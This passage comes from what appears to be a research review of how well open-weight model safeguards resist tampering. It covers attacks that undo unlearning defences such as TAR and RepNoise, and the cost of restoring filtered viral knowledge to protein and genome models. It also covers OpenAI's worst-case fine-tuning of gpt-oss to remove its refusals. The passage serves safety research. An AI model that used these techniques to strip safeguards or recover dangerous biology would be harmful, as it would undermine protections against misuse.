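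Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attacks five times with the designers' own code and published models, changing only how the training data was shuffled. At two of the three learning rates tested on RepNoise, the worst run left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. The original TAR paper reported that two of three attacks failed completely and one partly succeeded. Over five runs, each attack raised the WMDP-Bio score above 60% at least once, close to the score before unlearning.

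Other equally minor changes made the attacks more reliable, such as replacing the designers' training software with a widely used standard package or using a different learning rate schedule. The wording around the questions also affected the scores. The first published version of TAR scored at chance when the researchers gave it bare questions, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

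Fine-tuning on harmless data also largely undid both defences. A hundred innocuous examples largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on the general biology text it was supposed to retain restored most of its dangerous biology knowledge. By the reasoning behind Deeb and Roger's test, the model must still have had that knowledge after TAR training.

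Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR had resisted some attacks. In those attacks, the first few training steps were very unstable and seemed to damage the model, and a gentler start avoided this. They suspect that much of TAR's protection came from this instability, which agrees with Tamirisa's own observation that failed attacks leave the model bad at everything.

They also object that the original paper averaged its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Low-rank fine-tuning, a common method that trains small add-on matrices and needs little compute, got past the defence but accounted for only two of the 28. An attacker will use whatever works best, so the highest score among the attacks matters more than the average.

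Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. Some dangerous biology material had slipped into the data they used to preserve general ability, which explained the weakness to chat formatting. They cleaned the data and trained new models without that weakness. Qi's group confirmed the fix but found the new version too cautious about harmless biology questions. Tamirisa's group also traced the lack of randomness to a software library that had overridden their settings, so their test attacks had presented the data in orders already used in training. With this corrected, they agree that the outcome varies at 1,000 steps. They now claim resistance for 500 steps, where they found it consistent across different data orders.

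The narrower claim may well be true, since Qi's attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps. But an attacker who can run 500 steps can run 1,000, and the revised paper still reports uneven resistance to low-rank fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues compare a sensible claim to the rating on a household safe, which may certify that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. By that standard, the claim for TAR would be that it withstands certain kinds of fine-tuning for a fairly small number of steps.

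### Methods from 2026

Newer work tries to get similar resistance at lower cost. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes one explanation for why NPO fails so quickly. Ordinary unlearning may leave the weights at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small push in almost any direction undoes it. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for a flatter place:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ L_retain(θ) ]

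This resembles latent adversarial training, except that δ shifts the weights and L_forget is low when the model has forgotten. According to the survey, combining NPO with SAM matches TAR's resistance with far less computation. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), however, SAM helped in only some settings and often reduced general ability. That paper's own method makes its changes in the minor components of the model's activations, the directions along which they vary least. It consistently lowered scores after relearning in tests on biology, cybersecurity and historical dates.

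*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) has some of the latest results on WMDP-Bio. When NPO alone was used for unlearning on Zephyr-7B, fine-tuning on 60 examples from the forget set brought accuracy to 63%, almost the 64.4% that Łucki's group measured before any unlearning. With the paper's addition to NPO, accuracy after the same attack was 36%. This is a large improvement, but 60 examples is far less data than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien's group used to attack its filtered models.

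Larger attacks still succeed. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) fine-tuned several unlearned models for 200 steps, with eight examples per step, and none of the unlearning methods withstood this, including the paper's own. However, a developer can save the change that the paper's method makes to the weights and add it again after someone fine-tunes the model. This lowered scores on dangerous biology even in models fine-tuned directly on the forget set. A company that sells fine-tuning could do this cheaply for every customer, but only while it controls the weights.

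Resistance to fine-tuning is also only part of what a released model needs. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simpler methods can defeat recent defences. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, since manipulating prompts or activations takes far fewer resources. Tse and colleagues note that unlearning, like filtering, doesn't stop a capable model from using dangerous material in the prompt.

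These methods are hard to rank because most papers choose their own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis and offers a common set of nine attacks, which it ran on 21 open-weight models, some with defences. For now, the published evidence supports resistance to dozens of examples, or at best a few hundred steps of certain kinds of fine-tuning, in models of around eight billion parameters or fewer.

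### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

A more promising approach discards the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's predictions. (This is a different group from the one that studied DPO in GPT-2.) Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models.

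Their first experiment shows that a model that keeps its old weights can quickly relearn knowledge that no longer appears in its behaviour. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. As the ideal for comparison, they trained another model, called an oracle, on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions on both languages were almost identical to the oracle's. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A student that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

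In practice a developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. The students again resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and sometimes almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Results were similar for forgetting multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The quality of the unlearning mattered. On arithmetic, RMU removed less of the unwanted skill than another method and did more damage to the skills meant to be kept, and the student trained from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning.

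Starting from random weights costs about as much as pretraining again. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model only partly before repairing it:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to overwrite. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the model starts from random weights. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it nearly matches it on the abilities worth keeping. Higher values of α gave more resistance and took more compute. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels on only 0.01% of the training data.

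These results come from very small models and subjects that are easy to separate. A more realistic test used WMDP and Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. UNDO again slowed relearning in seven attack scenarios, but the model scored almost five points lower on MMLU, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair phase, which used text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. A developer with more compute might do better, but nobody has yet shown this for a large model.

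### Training on harmful text and removing it later

A developer who hasn't started training needs more compute to produce a model without dangerous knowledge by distillation than by filtering the training data. Distillation requires a full training run and then at least 60% of the compute of another, if the figures for small models hold for larger ones. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their corpus using less than 1% of the compute of one run. Distillation makes more sense for a model that already exists, for one the developer was going to distil anyway, or for material that filters can't find reliably.

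It is also unclear what a model would gain from training on harmful text if the dangerous knowledge is later removed, since successful removal would take most of the benefit with it. Some skill in neighbouring sciences might survive, but filtering out the harmful text before training does little measurable harm to those skills.

To reduce abusive language, a developer could pretrain a model on forum posts, use DPO to make it less toxic, and then train a fresh student on harmless text to imitate it. The student might learn the improved behaviour without the toxic vectors that DPO leaves in place. There appears to be no published experiment on this. The protection might be slight, because training on a few abusive examples could be enough to change the student's tone. Deeb and Roger's test couldn't settle how well the method works, because it relies on independent facts and a habit of speech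 doesn't divide into them.

Whichever material the developer removes, an intruder could still steal the original model before anyone deleted it, as with removable parameters.

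## The cost of putting filtered material back

Refusal training and unlearning look weak because people can undo them cheaply, and filtering should be judged by the same standard. If someone can restore the missing knowledge for a few dollars, filtering gives a developer little protection, and the case against training on harmful text is weaker than it first appears. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason that releasing their weights is acceptable.

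Restoring filtered knowledge takes compute, suitable data and the skill to use both. Compute is the easiest to measure, and the most careful measurements come from models of proteins.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models on filtered data and then undid the filtering. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. During training, the researchers hid 15% of the letters, and the model learned to predict them from the rest.

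The group trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens from a public collection of almost 50 million proteins. The table lists the four filters they tried from broadest to narrowest, and each removed everything that the later ones did.

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
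| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Families of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Families of viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The researchers tested how well the models predicted hidden letters in unfamiliar proteins, predicted which parts of a folded protein touch each other, and ranked mutations by how they affect a protein. They compared the rankings with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

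Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size, and raised it more in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size than the filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, it changed the loss by no more than 0.008 at any size. The effect is clearest when the models rank mutations. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, compared with 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the two models improved by almost the same amount.

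The effect varied a lot between virus families, though. About 78% of the largest model's loss of skill at predicting viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the group could be confident that filtering made mutation rankings worse. Filtering can't remove much ability where a model would have had little anyway, and the rankings hardly changed for the family that includes influenza.

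Broader filters raised the loss on viral proteins more, but not in proportion to the number of sequences they removed. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss 1.6 times as much.

### Recovery for under 80 dollars

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. They counted an ability as recovered once the model matched an unfiltered model of the same size. Since they checked only at intervals, they give each cost as a range.

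They calculated the compute as

(6N + 12Lsd) × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of fine-tuning tokens. The first term reflects the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The second covers the attention layers, with L the number of layers, s the length of the context and d the width of the model. The most expensive recovery took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at its peak, and the researchers assumed that fine-tuning would use 34% of that. The upper figure then takes

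24 × 10¹⁸ / (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,000 seconds

or about 20 hours. At $4 an hour, that costs $79.

The table applies the same conversion to the other sizes, for models trained with the broadest filter.

| Parameters | Predicting viral proteins | Cost | Ranking viral mutations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $1 | under 0.15 exaFLOPs | under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | under 0.15 | under $1 |
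| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |

Even the $79 is less than half a percent of what it would cost to pretrain the same model at the same rates. The costs for predicting viral proteins also come from bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses, on which the model recovered unusually slowly. At 650 million parameters, the model recovered on officially listed dangerous pathogens with 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs of compute, or about $4 to $6, and it had already recovered on the other human viruses by the first check. The headline figure therefore overstates the cost of restoring the knowledge the filter was meant to remove.

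The recovered models were good substitutes for unfiltered ones. After the researchers trained three-billion-parameter models of both kinds further on laboratory data, their correlations on viral proteins were within 0.001 of each other. Recovery made a model slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was about a tenth the size of the gain on viral ones.

Some ability came back without any viral data. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33%. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, fine-tuning on Wikipedia left the filter's effect intact. The difference may be because general knowledge of how mutations affect proteins also applies to viruses, while Wikipedia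 contains little specialised virology. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one still performed worse.

The study has several limits. The group trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some differences between sizes could be due to chance. They used only one architecture, which is relatively weak on viral proteins, and stopped training at 150,000 steps instead of ESM-2's usual 500,000. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing then, so the filter might look stronger after a full run. On the other hand, they tested only one kind of attack, and a cheaper one may exist. Their cost figures leave out finding and preparing the data, an omission they consider reasonable for proteins because most of the data is public. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, and no benchmark yet connects that skill to the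 ability to cause harm.

### Whether larger models cost more to restore

The amount of fine-tuning needed to undo filtering rose steeply with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Larger models improved faster per step, so they expected these models to need fewer fine-tuning tokens. But filtering had also left larger models further behind, which outweighed their faster learning, so they needed more fine-tuning tokens relative to their pretraining tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford had found the reverse in language models trained without medical text.

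Part of this disagreement may come from how much pretraining data each group used. Every protein model trained on the same 315 billion tokens, so a larger share always means more tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, roughly in proportion to their size, so their largest model trained on about 30 times as many tokens as their smallest. If the largest model had needed ten times as many tokens to recover as the smallest, the share would still have fallen by two thirds. The two studies could report opposite trends in the share even if the number of tokens needed to recover rose in both.

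The trend among the protein models is also less certain for the largest one. Fine-tuning the three-billion-parameter model takes 4.1 times as much compute per token as fine-tuning the 650-million-parameter one. Dividing its 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives a range of 3.4 to 5.9, which includes the smaller model's 4.1 to 4.6. The two may therefore have needed the same number of tokens, and the extra parameters may explain the whole difference in compute. The number of tokens needed rose clearly between the 150-million-parameter and 650-million-parameter models, from about 0.3 billion to about 1 billion.

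An attacker's cost depends on the total compute used, whatever share of pretraining that is. Restoring a model 100 times as large as the biggest protein model would cost up to $7,900 if it took the same number of tokens, and up to $79,000 if it took ten times as many. The first sum would deter few people other than hobbyists. The second would be a stronger deterrent, but it is still small for a well-funded group. Nobody has tested either case.

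### Restoring a genome model

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes to keep the model from helping anyone design human viruses. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses and held back 12 more for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on viruses that infect bacteria.

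They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. DNA has four letters, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have a perplexity of 4. The table gives the medians.

| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 training genomes | The 12 unseen genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

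The large drop on the training genomes could be mostly due to memorisation. On unseen genomes the model stayed close to guessing, and its advantage over the control was not statistically significant.

A second test gave somewhat better evidence of recovery. Black and colleagues tested how well each version of Evo 2 could predict which mutations in the spike protein of SARS-CoV-2 help the virus evade antibodies. No version had trained on that virus. They measured how often each version ranked a mutation that helps above one that does not, so guessing scores 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than guessing, and the model fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8. Someone interested only in this prediction would therefore gain nothing by restoring Evo 2, though they point out that one general model might serve many purposes they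 did not test.

It is hard to say how much of the filter's effect Black's group undid because, as Maiwald and colleagues observe, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without filtering. The group also had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process at once from a million letters to 4,096, which may have weakened the model before fine-tuning began. They tested only prediction, not the generation of new sequences.

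Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, recovered more capability from the same model. When they fine-tuned it on several species from one genus of viruses, its perplexity on another species in that genus fell to the level of harmless DNA from its original training data. This took 0.72 hours on an H100, or about $3 at the rate used above. Restoring some of its ability to rank mutations took 28.9 hours, or about $116, and raised its correlation with laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered protein model. They also found that a linear probe on Evo 2's activations could predict the effects of mutations about as well as the unfiltered protein model, without any fine-tuning.

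Recovery was much harder when the training data came only from other genera. In one family of viruses, 1,000 training steps lowered perplexity on the missing genus by about 20%, which still left it above the level for harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Maiwald and colleagues saw something similar in proteins, where removing some families had little effect on the rest. A biological model apparently needs data close to the missing virus, so restricting access to such data could make a filter harder to undo. The sequences of most known viruses are already public, so new restrictions would mainly protect data not yet published.

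### Pricing the filter in *Deep Ignorance*

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien's group had reported that four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours in total on two Nvidia H200 processors, or about 8.5 processor-hours per run. Maiwald's group rounds this up to 10 and assumes a price of $5 per processor-hour, so one run costs $50.

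The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a similar answer. For 6.9 billion parameters and 300 million tokens, it comes to

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 12.4 × 10¹⁸

or 12.4 exaFLOPs. At the rates used for the protein models, this would cost about $41. Pretraining one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 15,600 H100-hours, or some $62,000 at the same hourly price.

The $50 attack did not fully reverse the filtering, however. It was the longest that O'Brien and colleagues ran, and their filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one when it ended. Full recovery would cost more and might not be possible with that data. But each further 10,000 steps would add only about $50, so the cost of compute is unlikely to stop anyone.

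Stronger filters don't raise the cost much either. The method in *DETER*, which adds steps that make a model worse at the removed subject, increased the text a billion-parameter model needed from about 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million. By the same arithmetic, H100 time rose from about two seconds to 37. The test measured only how well the model predicted medical papers, but it shows that the compute cost can stay close to zero even after a twentyfold improvement in tamper resistance.

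### Data as the bottleneck

O'Brien and colleagues regard data as the main bottleneck. Their attack used the source papers of the WMDP benchmark, which cost more than $200,000 to build, about 4,000 times the price of the fine-tuning run. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes a suitable dataset is readily available.

This reply is largely right for technical text. O'Brien's group found that documents selected by their own classifier restored less knowledge than the WMDP papers did, which suggests that the quality of the data matters. Someone who wants to restore a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject has to know which papers are relevant, and may lack the training to judge.

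But $200,000 is a poor estimate of what an attacker would have to spend. Much of the work on WMDP went into questions that experts had to write and check, and fine-tuning on scientific papers doesn't require those questions. The collection of papers also already exists. Its creators share the biology part with researchers who apply for access, so anyone else would have to get approved or gather similar papers independently. Gathering them is laborious, but they come from the scientific literature, and language models can sort documents by subject cheaply, as they did for O'Brien's filter.

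Restoring dangerous knowledge could also be harder than WMDP results suggest, because the benchmark tests harmless knowledge related to the dangerous material. The details needed to make a working weapon may be scattered or unpublished, and fine-tuning on the surrounding literature might not supply them. In that case, however, an unfiltered model probably would not have learned them from the web either, so their absence would not be due to the filter.

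Developers can affect this cost through what they choose to release. A classifier that finds documents to remove could also help someone collect them again, so a company that filters for safety has a reason to keep both the classifier and the removed documents private. Maiwald's group withheld its models, removed data and fine-tuning code, and Black's group left out some details of its methods.

Offensive text is easy to find, and Li and colleagues took theirs from a public forum. Filtering it out of the training data therefore does little to stop an attacker who wants an abusive model, though it still affects how the model behaves for people who run it without safeguards and don't want it to be abusive. So the strongest objection to harmful pretraining, that it gives attackers something they could not easily add themselves, applies much more to technical knowledge than to offensive language.

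### Skill

Someone also has to run the fine-tuning and notice when it has gone wrong. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some actors may currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering as slowing or deterring adversaries without blocking them, and notes that reversing it has historically taken time and skill.

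For protein and genome data, the main requirement is probably skill. The sequences are public and the compute costs less than a good meal for most of the models tested, but a person still has to prepare biological data, adapt specialised software and interpret the results. Using those results to make anything would take laboratory expertise, which none of these experiments measured.

The skill needed to put filtered material back is likely to become less of a barrier. Coding agents can already do much of the engineering in a fine-tuning project, and O'Brien describes agents that run his experiments around the clock, which suggests they save a lot of labour. If one skilled person publishes a restored model, everyone else can download it without needing the skill themselves.

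### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit hacking, and the model scored 81% on the company's own test, compared with 90.5% for a version that kept the data. Someone who put the data back could therefore regain roughly 9.5 percentage points. Even if this cost nothing, it would add little to the ability the public model already has. An attacker with better security data than Moonshot removed could make the model more capable than the version that kept the data, and filtering cannot prevent that.

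The cut came after pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about what filtering from the start would achieve. It does suggest that a developer can remove security tasks without ruining a model's programming ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The post does not give the uncut version's score, so the cut may still have reduced performance somewhat.

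Restoring the removed skill would take different resources from restoring facts about biology. Security text is easy to find, but Moonshot also removed reinforcement learning tasks, in which a model tries something and software checks whether it worked. Building such tasks takes more expertise than collecting documents. The model's size is another obstacle. Maier reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would fill the memory of 70 H100s before any training began. Those processors would cost $280 an hour at the price used above. A company or criminal group could afford that, but running so many together takes considerable engineering skill. Hardware and skill therefore seem to be greater obstacles than data for this model.

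Nobody seems to have published a test of recovery since the weights came out in early November 2026. Outsiders can now check how well the public model finds and exploits flaws, but they can't repeat Moonshot's comparison unless the company releases the version that scored 90.5%. A useful test would be to fine-tune the public model on modest amounts of security data and record how quickly it closes the gap with that version.

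By Maier's account, Moonshot aims to keep open weights from extending the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. The company doesn't claim that the filter makes the model harmless. It says that proprietary models released three or more months earlier are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. It also expects defenders to benefit from open weights, for example when checking old code that rarely gets a security review. That aim is a reasonable principle for deciding when to release a model, but comparing abilities alone ignores that Moonshot, unlike the company behind a proprietary model, can't cut off people who use K3.1 Pro for attacks.

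## How the chance of release changes the choice

Training on toxic text makes a model's output less toxic while its safeguards are on and more toxic when they are off. Whether a developer gains from this training depends on how often people will run the model without them. The developer has to guess this before training, and a simple formula shows how accurate the guess needs to be.

### A break-even point

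Let p be the share of all use that happens with the safeguards removed. Let G be the gain from harmful pretraining while the safeguards hold, measured as how much less toxic the model is than a clean model with the same safeguards. Let L be the loss once they are off, measured as how much more toxic it is than a clean model that has none either. Harmful pretraining lowers average toxicity when

(1 − p) G > p L

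which is the same as

p < G / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even point. Below it, including the toxic text wins, and above it the clean model wins.

Li and colleagues published the scores needed for a worked example, though they did not make this calculation themselves. Under weak steering, their clean model scored 36.30 on ToxiGen and the model trained on 10% forum posts scored 16.25, so G is 20.05. Without steering the scores were 41.40 and 49.50, so L is 8.10. The break-even point is

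20.05 / (20.05 + 8.10) ≈ 0.71

On RealToxicityPrompts, the same two models have a G of 4.74 and an L of 14.93, so the break-even point is about 0.24. If half of all use happened without steering, a developer who relied on ToxiGen would include the forum posts, but one who relied on RealToxicityPrompts would leave them out.

The same calculation works for the other safeguards. L stays at 8.10 on ToxiGen and 14.93 on RealToxicityPrompts throughout.

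| Safeguard | ToxiGen: G | ToxiGen: break-even | RealToxicityPrompts: G | RealToxicityPrompts: break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 3.05 | 0.27 | 6.16 | 0.29 |
| Weak steering | 20.05 | 0.71 | 4.74 | 0.24 |
| DPO | 11.41 | 0.58 | 16.65 | 0.53 |

The DPO row depends on an extra assumption, that undoing DPO returns each model to its base model's toxicity. Lee and colleagues saw roughly this when they reversed DPO in GPT-2, but nobody has tried it on the Harvard models.

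After an open release, p also depends on the safeguard. For prompts and steering, p is probably close to 1, well above every break-even point in the table. DPO stays in place unless someone changes the weights. If the unmodified model accounts for more than half of use, toxic pretraining followed by DPO could still lower average toxicity after a release.

### Why average toxicity is a poor guide

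A toxicity score doesn't measure how much damage a text does. A hundred outputs that each score 50 have the same average as fifty that score 95 and fifty that score 5, but only the second set has fifty seriously abusive outputs. The damage also depends on who reads the text. An insult does more damage when a harasser sends it to its target than when a researcher reads it in a test.

A person who wants abusive text can also generate several answers and pick the worst. Suppose a clean model produces a usable insult 30% of the time and a toxic-trained one 40% of the time. The chance of getting at least one in ten attempts is 97% with the clean model and 99% with the toxic-trained one, so the difference in average toxicity makes almost no difference to the person most likely to do harm with the model.

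Rare but severe misuse causes a worse problem, because p is a share of use. When a model gains millions of harmless users, p falls, but no attacker has become less dangerous. For dangerous knowledge, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is more informative. If n people remove the safeguards and each independently has a probability q of causing serious harm, that chance is

1 − (1 − q)^n

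If we invent figures of 100,000 such people and a probability of one in a million each, it comes to almost 10%. If the model also had 100 million ordinary users, p would be about 0.001, and the formula would favour inclusion by a huge margin for every figure in the table.

A developer could try to fix this by making L very large. If L were a million times G, the break-even point would be about one in a million. But nobody can estimate p that precisely, so the answer would depend on a guess. For severe harms, it seems more sensible to decide whether the worst the model could do is acceptable.

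### Harm compared with the alternatives

L also needs adjusting, because it compares the model with a clean version of itself and an attacker isn't limited to those two. The attacker could fine-tune the clean model or download a different one. What counts is the added harm:

added harm = harm possible with this model − harm possible with the attacker's best alternative

Training on offensive language probably adds close to nothing to the harm a determined attacker can do. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already online, so someone who wants a racist chatbot can get one whether or not a developer trains on forum posts.

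People who never wanted abusive text would still be worse off. A hobbyist might run the base model without steering, or a company might weaken the effect of DPO by fine-tuning on its own documents. Both would get more toxic output than from a clean model, and neither would have looked for a more abusive alternative if given the clean one. So for offensive language, p should mainly reflect the chance of losing safeguards by accident. A developer could reduce that chance by publishing only the DPO-trained version, which would do little against attackers but would help other users.

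Dangerous knowledge is different because people who want to misuse it have worse alternatives to an unfiltered model. They can fine-tune a filtered model for very little money, but they have to find the right documents and know what to do with them. Another open model might already have the knowledge, in which case one developer's filter protects the public less, but how much less depends on how capable that other model is. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. A new release more capable than other open models may be the first model anyone can modify that has both dangerous knowledge and that level of general ability, and the added harm could then be large.

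The gain is also doubtful for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford's models learned to refuse medical questions better when token filtering had removed medical content from their training data. If G is zero, the break-even point is also zero, and any chance of release counts against including the text. A developer would then need another reason to include it, such as its value to legitimate users.

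### How likely the weights are to get out

For a developer who plans an open release, the weights are certain to get out. A developer who plans to stay closed can think of p as

p = r × s

where r is the chance that the weights get out and s is the share of all use that would then happen without safeguards. With an r of 10% and an s of 50%, p would be 0.05, below every break-even point for offensive language. A closed developer therefore has a much better case for toxic pretraining than an open one, provided that the benefit holds in larger models. For dangerous knowledge, even a small r matters.

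The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, when someone posted them on 4chan about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. A hacker also reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system that year, according to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that in July 2026 the security company Sysdig found ransomware that specifically targeted trained models on company networks. Such models are expensive to replace and may have no backup.

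The usual measure of protection against theft comes from a report by the research organisation RAND. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five security levels. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can keep out organised criminals and some insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand a government that has made it a priority target.

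In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, called this "well below what you need" against a country like China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can reach, both of which could slow the companies' research.

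Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which adds that Reuters could not verify the report. But Anthropic concedes much the same about governments in its own documents. In August 2026 it described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel methods as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no leading developer could stop them. Its earlier security standard, which AI Lab Watch quotes, also excluded state programmes that specifically target the company.

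These ratings describe defences and can't be turned into a value for r, but they do suggest that r is well above zero where a capable government wants the weights. A government is unlikely to steal a frontier model to generate slurs, and would probably keep the weights to itself, so such a theft adds little to p for offensive language. It might want the model partly for dangerous knowledge, though a government with a serious weapons programme may already have its own experts.

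A closed model's abilities can spread even if no one steals its weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from leading American models since at least late 2024 to train their own. The companies include Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, which have all published open weights. This kind of copying passes on only what a model writes, so safeguards that keep dangerous answers out of the output should also keep them out of the copy. Someone who steals the weights also gets the dangerous knowledge that those safeguards hold back.

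### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had until then usually measured how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to how a model will behave after other people retrain it.

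OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using the company's own reinforcement learning tools to train the larger of the two gpt-oss models. In one round of training, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability.

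The researchers trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used specialist questions and taught the model to search the web more effectively. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the participant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

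The biology results show why testing only the released version can mislead. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

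On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, then one of the company's strongest closed models, on one test and lower on the rest. Across four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 (a leading Chinese open model) with web search. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

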